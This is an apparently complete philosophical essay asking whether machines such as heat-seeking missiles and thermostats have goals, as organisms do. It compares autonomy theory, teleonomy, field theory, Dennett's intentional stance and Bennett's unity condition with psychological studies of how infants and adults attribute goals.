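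The infants meet most of the conditions. If someone moves a box while an infant is crawling towards it, the infant changes course, and infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place. Psychologists have told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then go straight to B, though they found little published evidence about this. But when a simple missile follows a flare, no other part of it is directed towards the aircraft. This difference explains why we readily call the mistake the infant's own.

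The account's implications for a bacterium are less clear. Barandiaran and Rama think that nervous systems and muscles made this kind of behavioural organisation possible, and a bacterium has neither. Its metabolism gives it standards of success, as in the original autonomy theory, but it may not have a web of habits to maintain. If it doesn't, the most demanding version of the theory separates animals with flexible behaviour from everything else, and the bacterium's swimming is more like the missile's homing than one might have expected.

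### Goals that belong to someone

Nahas thinks the feedback theorists got the order of explanation backwards when they used machines to explain the purposes of organisms. On this view, every goal belongs to an agent, and a machine has a function because it contributes to a goal that some agent is pursuing. A hammer is for driving nails because people drive nails. We therefore have to understand agents before we can understand what machines are for.

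Nahas describes an agent as something that pursues a way of life. A bird feeds, builds a nest, escapes from hawks and raises its young, and these activities fit together over its lifetime, whereas a missile does one thing once. This account helps with a problem in the behavioural definitions by giving a reason to choose one description of a goal over another. A cat waiting by a mousehole is after food, and not just a certain pattern of movement, because eating fits into the rest of what cats do.

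The claim about artefacts is very plausible for a missile's extrinsic purpose. But it doesn't show that a missile has no goal of its own, just as it doesn't show this of a sheepdog. That conclusion depends on the claim that every goal needs an agent. Someone who thinks a missile made by chance in a scrapyard would still be directed at an airliner has no reason to accept that claim, except as a decision about how to use the word "goal".

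Defining goal-directedness in terms of agency also risks circularity. If we recognise an agent by its many goal-directed activities, and an activity is goal-directed only when it belongs to an agent, we need some other way to recognise one or the other. Nahas compares two recent approaches with this problem in mind. The autonomy theory gives a physical account of what an agent is, but allows goals only a narrow content. The "ecological" approach, which Nahas develops, accounts better for the variety of things organisms pursue, but may not specify clearly enough which systems it applies to. A bacterium swimming towards sugar probably qualifies as an agent on both approaches, but a machine that does many things is harder to classify.

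### Ends without purposes

Many biologists thought they could do without purposes in any such sense. In the first half of the twentieth century, some were so wary of mentioning purposes that they would say a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh suggested that this caution was unnecessary, because a biologist can recognise that behaviour is directed at an end without claiming that the end caused it. He proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" to avoid confusion with Aristotle's teleology.

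Ernst Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" but narrowed it to processes controlled by a program. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, explain that he contrasted these with "teleomatic" processes, which reach an end only because of natural laws, as when a rock falls until something stops it or a hot iron cools. In an organism, the program is in the genes. Natural selection produced it, and cells carry it out as the organism develops and behaves. In 1974 Mayr declared that this solved the problem of teleology.

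Mayr's definition, unlike Kant's, covers some machines as well as organisms. He applied it to computers, so a map-guided missile with an onboard computer belongs in the same class as the bacterium. A direct-wired missile is harder to classify because its wires don't carry out coded instructions. If a fixed arrangement of wires counts as a program, it is hard to say why the shape of the marble's bowl doesn't.

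Babcock and McShea object that genes can't supply what goal-directed behaviour most needs, which is information about where the target is. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west. Their genes build the machinery that bends the stem, but don't contain the sun's position. In a greenhouse with a fixed lamp, the daily movement stops. This objection seems weaker than they think, because a program can contain the instruction "bend towards the light, wherever it is" without specifying the light's position. Similarly, a missile's computer can steer it towards an aircraft without having the flight path in advance. The genes of *E. coli* may likewise account for its tendency to swim towards sugar without containing any information about where the sugar is.

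Nahas objects instead that teleonomy leaves out the agent, just as the feedback theory did. A program can explain how a bacterium comes to swim up a gradient without explaining how reaching the top could be good for it. Mayr's supporters can reply that nothing further needs explaining, because the bacterium's genes and surroundings account for its swimming, feeding and dividing, and "good for it" is just shorthand for its continuing to divide. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether one thinks living things' interests are facts that biology ought to explain or a convenient summary of facts it has already explained.

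### Guidance from outside

McShea and Babcock also put the bacterium and the missile in one class, but they look for the source of goal-directedness outside both. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) traces the search for inner purposes to Aristotle, who thought that an artisan directs a piece of metal from outside, while a living thing has its own source of change within. McShea and Babcock argue that all direction comes from outside.

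They call whatever does the directing a field, by which they mean any physical structure that is larger than the thing it directs, surrounds it and can affect it consistently. It may be a true physical field, like the earth's magnetic field, which guides sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched. It may also be a gradient of food around a bacterium, the sound of a ship around a torpedo, or the sloping bank that returns rainwater to a lake. The size of the field explains persistence, because a torpedo or a bacterium that strays is usually still inside it. It also explains plasticity, because either can start from anywhere in the field.

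A dung beetle has to roll its ball of dung away from the pile quickly, before other beetles steal it, and a straight line is the fastest way. Babcock and McShea (2023) report in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that researchers fixed small shields to beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. The beetle can't keep its course without the Milky Way, which is outside its body. A wristwatch that corrects itself by signals from a phone also depends on something outside itself.

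An embryo seems to be a counterexample, since it develops from within. McShea and Babcock answer that "outside" has to mean outside the thing the field guides. Chemical gradients much larger than a cell affect where each cell goes and what it becomes, and these gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cell. Electrical fields can play a similar role. If researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of what remains, it can grow a head at each end. If they cut it again, it grows two heads again, although its genes haven't changed.

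Field theory applies to the marble too, because gravity guides it towards the bottom of the bowl. McShea and Babcock accept this, and add that goal-directedness comes in degrees. They rank a system by how many levels of guidance are nested within it, and by how many such nested arrangements it has side by side. The marble has one level, and nothing relevant happens inside it. A bacterium has some further guidance within it, and a beetle has much more, since it also steers around obstacles, grows, heals and regulates its hormones. This ranking at least puts the marble below the bacterium, whereas a ranking by the number of disturbances each can correct might not.

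They also ask those who limit purposes to living things why purpose should have appeared at exactly the moment life did. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks life and purpose are two different things. Autonomy theorists don't think so, because on their theory the closure that makes something alive also gives it purposes. The challenge is still useful, because life presumably developed in stages, and a theory that ties purpose to life should expect purpose to have done so too.

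A field alone can't determine which way a thing will go. Two torpedoes can travel through the same sound from a ship, but one with its rudder connected backwards will steer away from the ship. Babcock and McShea consider a similar case, an organism that swims towards light when young and away from it later because a gene has switched. They count two goal-directed systems, the organism in the light and the gene under the control of some larger field in the body. Even if that is true of the gene, the light is the same before and after the switch. Something inside the organism determines whether it approaches or escapes, so the field supplies a direction but not a goal.

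Memory is a further difficulty, because a tracking missile whose target has disappeared into a cloud keeps turning for a few seconds by using stored numbers. No heat reaches it during that time, and the numbers are inside the missile, not around it. McShea and Babcock try to account for the human version by suggesting that an intention is itself a kind of field, which surrounds our quicker thoughts and draws them back when they wander. They admit that little is known about how the brain does this. For the missile, it is simpler to say that signals it received earlier from outside can guide it from within.

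Field theory also explains little about what is good for the thing a field guides. One of its examples is a moth that persistently circles a light bulb. Most people would say that something has gone wrong, because the moth gains nothing and may burn itself. The autonomy theory can explain why, since circling the bulb wastes energy that the moth needs to live. But on field theory, the light guides the moth just as sugar guides a bacterium.

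### A machine that rebuilds itself

Every machine on the list so far has needed people to build and repair it. Suppose engineers improve the solar-powered cart until it can replace its own worn parts. At first it takes new wheels from a store that people keep filled. Later it gathers scrap metal and makes wheels, motors, circuits and solar panels, as well as the tools to make them. After ten years, none of its original parts remain. If it stops finding light or scrap, it falls apart within months.

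The improved cart fits Kant's description almost exactly, because its parts now produce one another. It also has most of what Jonas thought machines lacked. Defenders of the autonomy theory should accept that the cart has purposes, since the theory is about how a thing is organised and not what it is made of. It would be odd to grant a purpose to a bacterium and deny one to the cart only because they are made of different materials. The aim of keeping itself going can be the cart's own even though engineers gave it that aim, because a goal can originate with one person and belong to another. After ten years, nobody may remember what the engineers wanted.

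If this is right, whether something has purposes doesn't depend on its being alive in the ordinary sense. Many machines already do a little of what the cart does, such as a robot that returns to its charging station, so there is no obvious point at which the cart's purposes begin. On Nahas's view, the important question would be whether the cart's activities add up to a way of life, and gathering scrap, avoiding floods and making spare parts before winter might well do so. Under Mayr's definition and field theory, the cart is goal-directed from the start, and rebuilding itself is only one more thing it does.

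If a missile could patch its own wires, make its own fuel from the air and pursue an aircraft for weeks, then under the autonomy theory it would have a purpose, which is to keep itself going. But catching the aircraft would destroy the missile, so by the theory's own standard it would do better to lose its target. The pursuit then looks like something its makers have imposed on it. So self-maintenance can give a missile a purpose of its own, but that purpose need not be to catch the aircraft.

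### Organisms that destroy themselves

Some organisms, like missiles, destroy themselves when they attack. When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of the bee's body, killing the bee. Some strains of *E. coli* make a poison that kills rival bacteria, and a cell releases it by bursting. If a creature's purposes all come from maintaining itself, the bee can't be stinging for a purpose of its own.

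Barandiaran and Rama can explain human cases more easily than a theory based on metabolism can. A hunger striker may be keeping the commitments that make her who she is, and their standard covers this kind of identity as well as the body. Her death will end those commitments too, but Barandiaran and Rama could say that she is preserving her identity for as long as she has one, which makes sense of her choice. They could not say anything comparable about a bursting bacterium.

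An autonomy theorist might instead appeal to the hive, which maintains itself and which the bee's attack protects. But an air force also maintains itself by recruiting people, repairing its bases and ordering new missiles, and a missile that destroys an attacking aircraft helps it continue. If belonging to the hive gives the bee's sting a purpose, belonging to the air force should give the missile's attack one too. In each case the purpose would belong to the larger system.

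A bee's sting releases a scent that draws other bees to the same spot, so under field theory their attack counts as goal-directed whether or not they survive it. Natural selection can also explain the attack, since workers that defend the hive protect close relatives who share their genes. But neither account shows that the bee, unlike the missile, has a stake in the attack.

The bee still differs from the missile in what it does before the attack. It has needs and meets them by flying to flowers, feeding and finding its way home, and stinging is one unusual act in that life. An ordinary missile does nothing but attack. This is a good reason to say that the bee has purposes of its own and the missile doesn't, but a weaker reason to say that the attack is one of them, because a stinging bee serves the hive much as the missile serves the air force.

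## When does explaining by goals add anything to explaining by mechanism?

A biologist can predict much of what a honeybee does by assuming that it is looking for nectar, but could not do so by tracing each flight through its nerve cells. If the engineer who designed a missile can work out everything it will do from the circuit diagram, it is unclear what she would learn by adding that it is trying to hit an aircraft. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jonathan Bennett proposed tests for when explaining by goals is justified. Both tests depend on how much goals help people to explain and predict behaviour, and a machine could pass either.

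### Three ways to predict a missile

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting a chess computer's next move. They work for missiles too. Suppose an aircraft banks left in front of a heat-seeking missile.

An engineer taking the physical stance predicts what the missile will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Heat falls on the left of the sensor and raises a voltage there, which drives a current through the fin motors. The fins tilt, and the air pushes the missile's nose to the left. Working this out is laborious, but the physical stance is the only one from which she can predict a breakdown. If a soldered joint has cracked, she can work out that the fins won't move.

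From the design stance, she ignores the materials and assumes that each part works as designed. People do this when they look at an alarm clock to see when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the steering is designed to turn the missile through half the angle to the heat, and the aircraft is 20 degrees to the left, she predicts a turn of 10 degrees to the left.

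An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the missile as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position and sensors, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. A pilot who knows only that the missile is pursuing him can predict that if he turns left, it will too.

This last kind of prediction is the riskiest, because it assumes both that the parts are working and that the design is good. But by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Dennett thought an opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it.

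The intentional stance predicts the missile's behaviour less well if the pilot releases a flare. A rational missile that wanted to hit the aircraft would ignore the flare if it could tell the difference. The pilot can correct his prediction by supposing that the missile "believes" the flare is an aircraft. But he knows to suppose this only because somebody has told him how heat-seekers work, so he is relying on the design stance.

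### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, claiming that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He saw that this might count too many things as believers. One could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excluded the lectern because we already know that it will do nothing, and make up the beliefs and desires to fit.

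A thermostat is harder to exclude, since someone who doesn't understand how it works can use the intentional stance to predict when it will turn off the boiler. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, though with very little content. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The steering circuit of a simple missile could likewise keep a solar panel facing the sun, so very little about the circuit is specific to aircraft.

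Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to give the device a different job, until its states could hardly be about anything except heating that room. Dennett held that there is "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to represent the world, and that people differ from thermostats enormously but only in degree.

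### Would a cleverer observer see no goals?

In the 1971 paper, Dennett wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how a particular observer tries to predict what it will do. An obvious objection is that the same missile would then have a goal for a pilot who needs the intentional stance to predict it, but not for an engineer who doesn't. It seems absurd that the missile should lose its goal when somebody studies its wiring.

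Robert Nozick applied the objection to people by imagining Martians clever enough to predict everything we do from the movements of particles. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. If we have beliefs only when an observer needs to assume them to predict what we do, we would have none from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett replied that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed a real regularity, however accurate their predictions.

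Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a more exact account of what such observers miss. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black, ten white, repeated, with the following exceptions" is much shorter if there are only a few stray dots. With enough stray dots, the exceptions make the description no shorter than the list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

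More than one pattern can be real in the same data. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. If both make money, neither has grounds to call the other's pattern an illusion.

His best example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. Someone who knows this rule can calculate the grid's whole future. In principle, one could arrange the cells to work as a chess-playing computer. To predict its next move from the rule, one would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but a chess player who recognised that it was playing chess could often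 guess the move in her head. Explaining by goals is extremely useful here even though nothing about the mechanism is hidden.

Suppose someone records a simple missile's turns every tenth of a second for half a minute, making a list of 300 entries. Given the aircraft's track, the description "it keeps turning towards the aircraft" could replace most of the list, so the missile's pursuit is a real pattern. But "it turns through half the angle to the strongest heat" would replace the list more exactly, because it also covers the missile's turns towards flares. The chess player in the grid gives us a reason to use goals even when we know the mechanism, but the missile's goal seems to save no work beyond what the steering rule already saves.

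Dennett's reply therefore answers Nozick better than it justifies attributing goals to missiles. It shows that a goal can be a fact about behaviour and not about the observer. But Searle's falling stone also produces a real pattern by this criterion. To exclude it, Dennett could repeat what he said about the lectern, that we learn nothing new by taking the intentional stance towards it. But what counts as new depends on what each observer already knows, so whether the stone has a goal would again depend on the observer. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a stricter criterion based on how simply one can interpret a physical system as having the pattern.

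### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thought Dennett needed a principle that would exclude the thermostat. Chemistry can explain an animal's movements more deeply and precisely than wants and thoughts can, so we need a reason to mention wants and thoughts at all. Bennett's preferred reason was that goals can bring together pieces of behaviour that have nothing else in common. He preferred this to saying that we don't know the chemistry, or that we are free to describe things however we like. Another possible reason is that chemistry can't explain some movements, but nobody believes that any more.

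He turned this into a requirement that he called the unity condition. According to Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a system's goals are genuine only if there is some class of its behaviour that

1. falls under a single account, on which the system acted each time because it thought this was the way to get some kind of goal, G, and
2. does not fall under any one mechanistic generalisation.

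The thermostat meets the first requirement in a rudimentary way. We can describe it as doing what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The second description covers all the same behaviour without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal, and a single mechanism explains that behaviour. Bennett held that in such a case the goal-based account is false as well as unnecessary.

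Explaining by goals adds something when an animal seeks food in many ways. It may run after a rabbit it can see, dig for one it can smell, or keep still when it hears one coming. These behaviours use different muscles, or the same muscles differently, and different senses trigger them. No single description of smells, sights or sounds covers all the occasions, but on each one the animal had evidence that it could do something to get food. The behaviours have in common only that they were likely to get it food. We can't say what the occasions share, or what the behaviours share, without mentioning getting food, and this entitles us to explain the behaviour by a desire for food. That explanation also lets us predict that the animal will go after the next rabbit, even if we can't say how.

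Bennett supported the condition with the example of a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. It seems natural to say that the chameleon wants the fly. Bennett expected that if we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and take back the claim that the chameleon wants the fly.

Because the number of mechanisms can vary, he treated the distinction as a matter of degree. He thought we should reject the goal when one mechanism produces all the behaviour and accept it when thousands do. For many cases in between, he called talk of goals "permissible but not very good".

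### A creature with one way of catching flies

Donald Davidson took the condition to mean that an animal could lose its goals because a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anybody knows about it. This gives him a simpler answer than Dennett's to the problem of the cleverer observer. On his view, studying a missile's wiring doesn't take away its goal, though it may show that the missile never had one.

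Christopher Peacocke objected that if we discovered a creature with only one way of catching flies, Bennett would have to say that it wasn't really trying to catch them. Bennett answered that this depends on what "one way" means. If the creature always makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he believed there was no strong intuition that it has a goal, and he would have thought less of his theory if it implied that the creature has wants and thoughts. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of clue, it does seem to want flies, but then it satisfies Bennett's condition, since nothing mechanistic unites the clues.

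The second half of this answer is stronger because it shows that an animal can have goals without a wide range of movements, as long as it can recognise an opportunity in various ways. The first half depends on readers sharing Bennett's reaction. Many people who know that a frog will snap at a rolling pellet still say that it wants to eat flies, and they may not change their minds when they learn how simple the mechanism is.

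### Two missiles

A "one-rule missile" has a single heat-seeker and always turns through half the angle to the strongest heat. Engineers also build a slower "many-sensor missile" that can stay in the air for an hour and has a heat-seeker, radar, a camera and microphones. It can chase an aircraft from behind, head it off, approach low behind hills, circle until the aircraft comes out of a cloud, or glide towards it with the motor off.

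| | One-rule missile | Many-sensor missile |
|---|---|---|
| What Dennett would ask: does treating it as an agent predict what it does? | Yes, but no better than its steering rule | Yes, often with much less work than tracing its rules |
| How easily could its control system do another job? | Easily: it could turn a solar panel | Only with extensive changes |
| What Bennett would ask: does one mechanistic generalisation cover its pursuit? | Yes | No |
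| Does it have a goal? | Dennett: to a very small degree. Bennett: no | Both: to some degree |

Bennett's verdict on the one-rule missile allows for the fact that the angle to the heat can take any value. He counted inputs as one kind if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters, and he did the same for outputs. Angles of 5 and 30 degrees are therefore inputs of the same kind, and a small turn and a large one are outputs of the same kind.

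Suppose each of the many-sensor missile's four senses can set off each of its five approaches. Describing its pursuit without mentioning a goal would then take twenty rules. One might have the missile fly low around a hill when it detects engine noise from the other side, and another might have it circle when its radar picks up an aircraft inside a cloud. Someone who has seen nineteen of these rules could reasonably expect the twentieth if she thinks the missile is after aircraft, but the nineteen rules alone would give her no reason to expect it.

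Her bet is reasonable only if it is no accident that the rules occur together. Bennett illustrates this with Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. These happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system of local government. Since this is a coincidence, we have no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. An animal's ways of getting food are not a coincidence, because natural selection kept them for getting food, or because the animal can learn new ones. Bennett allows that a designer could also explain why the rules occur together, and the missile's engineers included all twenty rules so that it would reach aircraft.

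This makes a missile's history matter. If a storm happened to assemble a copy of the many-sensor missile, the copy would still satisfy the unity condition, but seeing nineteen of its rules would give us no reason to expect the twentieth. Bennett held that wants and thoughts are nothing unless they help to explain behaviour, so he would have to deny that the copy had wants or thoughts unless it could learn.

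The two missiles also respond differently to flares. Bennett describes an animal that catches flies but sometimes eats a bit of bark that blows past. If it passes up every other chance to eat bark and has other ways of catching flies, we have reason to say that it wanted a fly and made a mistake. Similarly, the many-sensor missile might ignore flares whenever its camera has a clear view, and follow one only in fog. We could then say that it was pursuing an aircraft and mistook the flare for one, without asking what its designers wanted. We have no such reason with the one-rule missile, because it responds to every flare as it does to an aircraft.

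Colin Allen, in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, suggests that it matters whether a system can distinguish its representations from reality, as people do when they check what they see by touching it. A thermostat can't distinguish a cold room from someone pushing on its coil. A missile whose camera can override its heat sensor has at least a little of this ability.

Dennett and Bennett therefore disagree mainly about the one-rule missile, and even there they disagree less than they seem to. Bennett quotes Dennett's later remark that when we confirm a much too simple mechanical explanation, "this really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". If Dennett had applied this consistently, he would have had to give up even the half-dozen thin beliefs he attributes to the thermostat.

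### Does Bennett penalise simplicity?

On Bennett's view, a missile that follows one rule has no goal even if it hits every aircraft, while a missile with many sensors may have one even if it usually misses. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has no goal either, because it steers by a single rule, and its need for the sugar doesn't change that. Bennett says much the same of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water.

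But a system doesn't fail because it has few parts, since a missile could have ten thousand components and still follow one rule. A system also doesn't need a separate part for every kind of action. Descartes argued that no machine could act as people do in all the circumstances of life, because it would need a different organ for each action. Bennett replied that a brain can contain a vast number of mechanisms, and that two of them can share most of their matter.

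This matters if engineers replace the twenty rules with one short program that predicts the results of various manoeuvres and chooses the one most likely to reach the aircraft. Improving the design in this way would not take away the missile's goal. Bennett can accept this, because the missile still responds to different kinds of signal with different kinds of movement. The single generalisation that now covers all these responses is that the missile does whatever it calculates will get it to the aircraft, which is hardly an alternative to explaining its behaviour by a goal.

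A more awkward problem is how to count kinds of input. Heat radiation, light and radar waves are all electromagnetic waves that differ only in wavelength. If wavelength is just another parameter, three of the missile's four senses reduce to one. Bennett says we should go by how the inputs strike the animal, not how they strike us. For a missile, that presumably means whether separate circuits handle them. But all four sensors might feed a single estimate of the aircraft's bearing, which alone controls the steering. One engineer could then count four mechanisms, while another counted one mechanism with four inputs. Allowing for degrees makes this problem less damaging, since few verdicts depend on an exact number, but we still lack a rule for counting.

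Showing that a goal adds nothing to an explanation also does not by itself show that there is no goal. The average height of a crowd adds nothing to a complete list of everyone's heights, but the crowd still has an average height. Similarly, someone who defines a goal as an end that behaviour persistently tends towards can say that the one-rule missile has one, and that the steering rule explains how. Bennett's argument works better against wants and thoughts, because we attribute them to others mainly to explain what they do. We have no reason to suppose that a missile wants anything if its every turn follows from one rule, but it may still be heading for the aircraft in a way that a stone is not.

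Bennett offered the unity condition as a requirement for wants and thoughts, but he expected that they require more, perhaps including certain connections between the inner routes from input to output. The many-sensor missile could therefore pass this test, with behaviour varied enough to make goals useful in explaining it, and still not want to hit anything.

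## Do people see goals where there are none?

In 1950 Richard Taylor argued that people who see a goal in a machine's movements are tacitly reading human purposes into them. Two psychologists had already shown that it takes very little to make people see a pursuit.

### A triangle with a bad temper

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cutouts that they moved slightly between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described the shapes as living things, usually people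 but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a common version, two men fought over a woman.

The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, so their answers can't show whether viewers do this unprompted. But their answers agreed closely, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. A third group of 44 had the same instructions but watched the film in reverse, and their stories varied much more.

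In the original film, the large triangle goes round the house twice behind the other two shapes, and nearly everyone saw it as chasing them. In the backward film, the two small shapes move behind the large one. Of the nine students who made clear which side they thought was responsible for this movement, four wrote that the small shapes were chasing the large one and five that the large one was leading them. Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers use the rest of the story to decide which shape is the source of the movement. A missile's path also doesn't show whether the missile or its target is the source of the movement. A glider on a long cable follows an aircraft through every turn too, and someone too far away to see the cable might think the glider was chasing the aircraft.

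People can call a cardboard triangle angry without believing it has feelings. Heider and Simmel used words such as "chases" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Some of the students may have used such words for the same reason. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* reports that other researchers replicated the result with adults and children, but *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many later researchers used the same film.

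### Infants and the shortest path

Infants tend to look longer at events that go against their expectations. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) credit György Gergely and Gergely Csibra with first using looking time to show that infants expect efficient movement. In the experiments, infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. Infants looked longer if the small circle kept jumping than if it moved in a straight line, even though only the straight path was new to them.

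Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, report this result for infants of 9 and 12 months. They explain it by a "principle of rational action": infants connect a movement with its end state and the physical obstacles, and expect the most sensible way of reaching that end, such as jumping when something is in the way.

In the original report, *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues interpreted the infants as seeing a rational agent with intentions. By 1998 Csibra and Gergely preferred a more modest interpretation. An infant can see the small circle as heading for the large one without supposing that it wants to get there, because the infant needs to consider only the obstacle and the end state. They conceded that they couldn't show that the infants weren't attributing a mind to the circle.

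If Csibra and Gergely are right, people can see a goal in something without seeing a mind in it, and may do so before they understand beliefs. An adult who says that a missile is heading for an aircraft may therefore not be treating the missile as a person. Csibra and Gergely add that this way of explaining behaviour fails when someone acts on a false belief. It works for a missile that follows a real aircraft, but not for a cat waiting for a mouse that isn't there, because that mouse exists only in the cat's expectations.

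Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, used a scene closer to a missile's flight. Infants watched one animated ball chase another and then either catch it or fail to. The experimenters kept the amount of movement equal in the two endings so that it couldn't explain the infants' responses. They also showed the same endings after a beginning without a chase. They concluded that infants connect a chase with its probable ending, which suggests that infants see more in a chase than two moving balls.

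An expectation of efficiency may begin much earlier. Liu et al. (2019) tested 152 three-month-old infants, who were too young to reach for objects and pick them up. When a person changed the state of an object by touching it, the infants looked longer if the reach took an unnecessarily long path. They showed no strong preference when the person picked the object up and moved it. The expectation therefore does not require experience of reaching, but the infants did not apply it to every reach.

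The effect with 12-month-olds has also held up. In a control experiment for *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants watched a character approach an object after another character had cleared the way. They looked longer when the approaching character took a needless detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, so the data were about 324 times as probable if infants look longer at detours as if they don't.

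### Which cues does a missile give?

Some researchers have thought that infants learn about goals from people and gradually extend the idea to other things. Others have proposed a specialised system that responds to anything with suitable features, such as moving by itself. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) tested these views in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* with 5-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to people. The infants watched a cardboard box that seemed to move by itself and attributed a goal to it too. This favours the specialised system, since infants that young have had little time to extend the idea of goals beyond people.

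Infants notice whether an object moves by itself. In *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009) found that infants of about the same age were surprised when an inert box spontaneously reversed direction, but not when a self-propelled one did. However, *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several findings that an object starting to move by itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal. Csibra and Gergely, for example, report that infants still expected the small circle to take the shortest path after the experimenters removed every sign that it was alive or moving by itself.

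Infants also don't always see goals in a mechanism's movements. Hofer and colleagues found in 2005 that 9-month-olds treated the movements of a mechanical claw as goal-directed only if they could see that a human hand was holding it.

| Cue | How infants respond | Does a direct-wired missile give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving by itself | They expect different behaviour from the object, but don't always see a goal | Yes |
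| Changing course to suit the surroundings | They expect a shape to stop jumping when nothing is in its way | Partly: it follows a turning aircraft but can't find a way round a hill |
| Taking an efficient path | They look longer at needless detours | It depends on the steering rule |

A calculation shows how much the steering rule matters. Suppose a missile is at a distance *d* from an aircraft that flies straight on, at right angles to the line between them. Let *r* be the aircraft's speed divided by the missile's. A missile that always points at the aircraft, and one that heads straight for the meeting point, fly distances of

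tail-chase = *d*/(1 − *r*²)

interception = *d*/√(1 − *r*²).

If the aircraft is 3 kilometres away and flies half as fast as the missile, the tail-chaser flies 4 kilometres and the interceptor about 3.5. An observer who knows that the aircraft won't turn should, by the principle of rational action, find the tail-chaser's path needlessly long, and the interceptor should look more as if it were aiming at something. But both missiles steer by feedback, so the observer can learn from the path lengths which missile has the better steering rule for this target, but much less about whether either has a goal.

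Going round obstacles can mislead people in a similar way. Okasha describes the Portia spider, which hunts by making long detours that take it out of sight of its prey. It seems to survey the ground carefully before it sets off, as if planning its route. But he cites the psychologist Louise Barrett for experiments in which the spider chose its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its view. Anyone who thought the spider had a plan would be wrong about how it hunts, though it could still have been heading for its prey.

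### Scientists in a hurry

Training reduces the readiness to see purposes but doesn't remove it. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists, some of them under time pressure, to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some explanations gave natural things an unwarranted purpose, along the lines of "trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted more of these when they had to answer quickly. *The Psychologist* reports that humanities scholars did the same in a follow-up study. The humanities scholars accepted fewer such explanations than college students did, and no more than the scientists did.

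This experiment is less relevant to missiles than the ones with moving shapes, because its statements were about why things in nature exist or happen, and no one disputes that factories make missiles to hit aircraft. But the result does matter for philosophers who test definitions of goals against their own judgements about marbles and thermostats, because their long education may not have rid them of the tendency.

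### How much does a bias prove?

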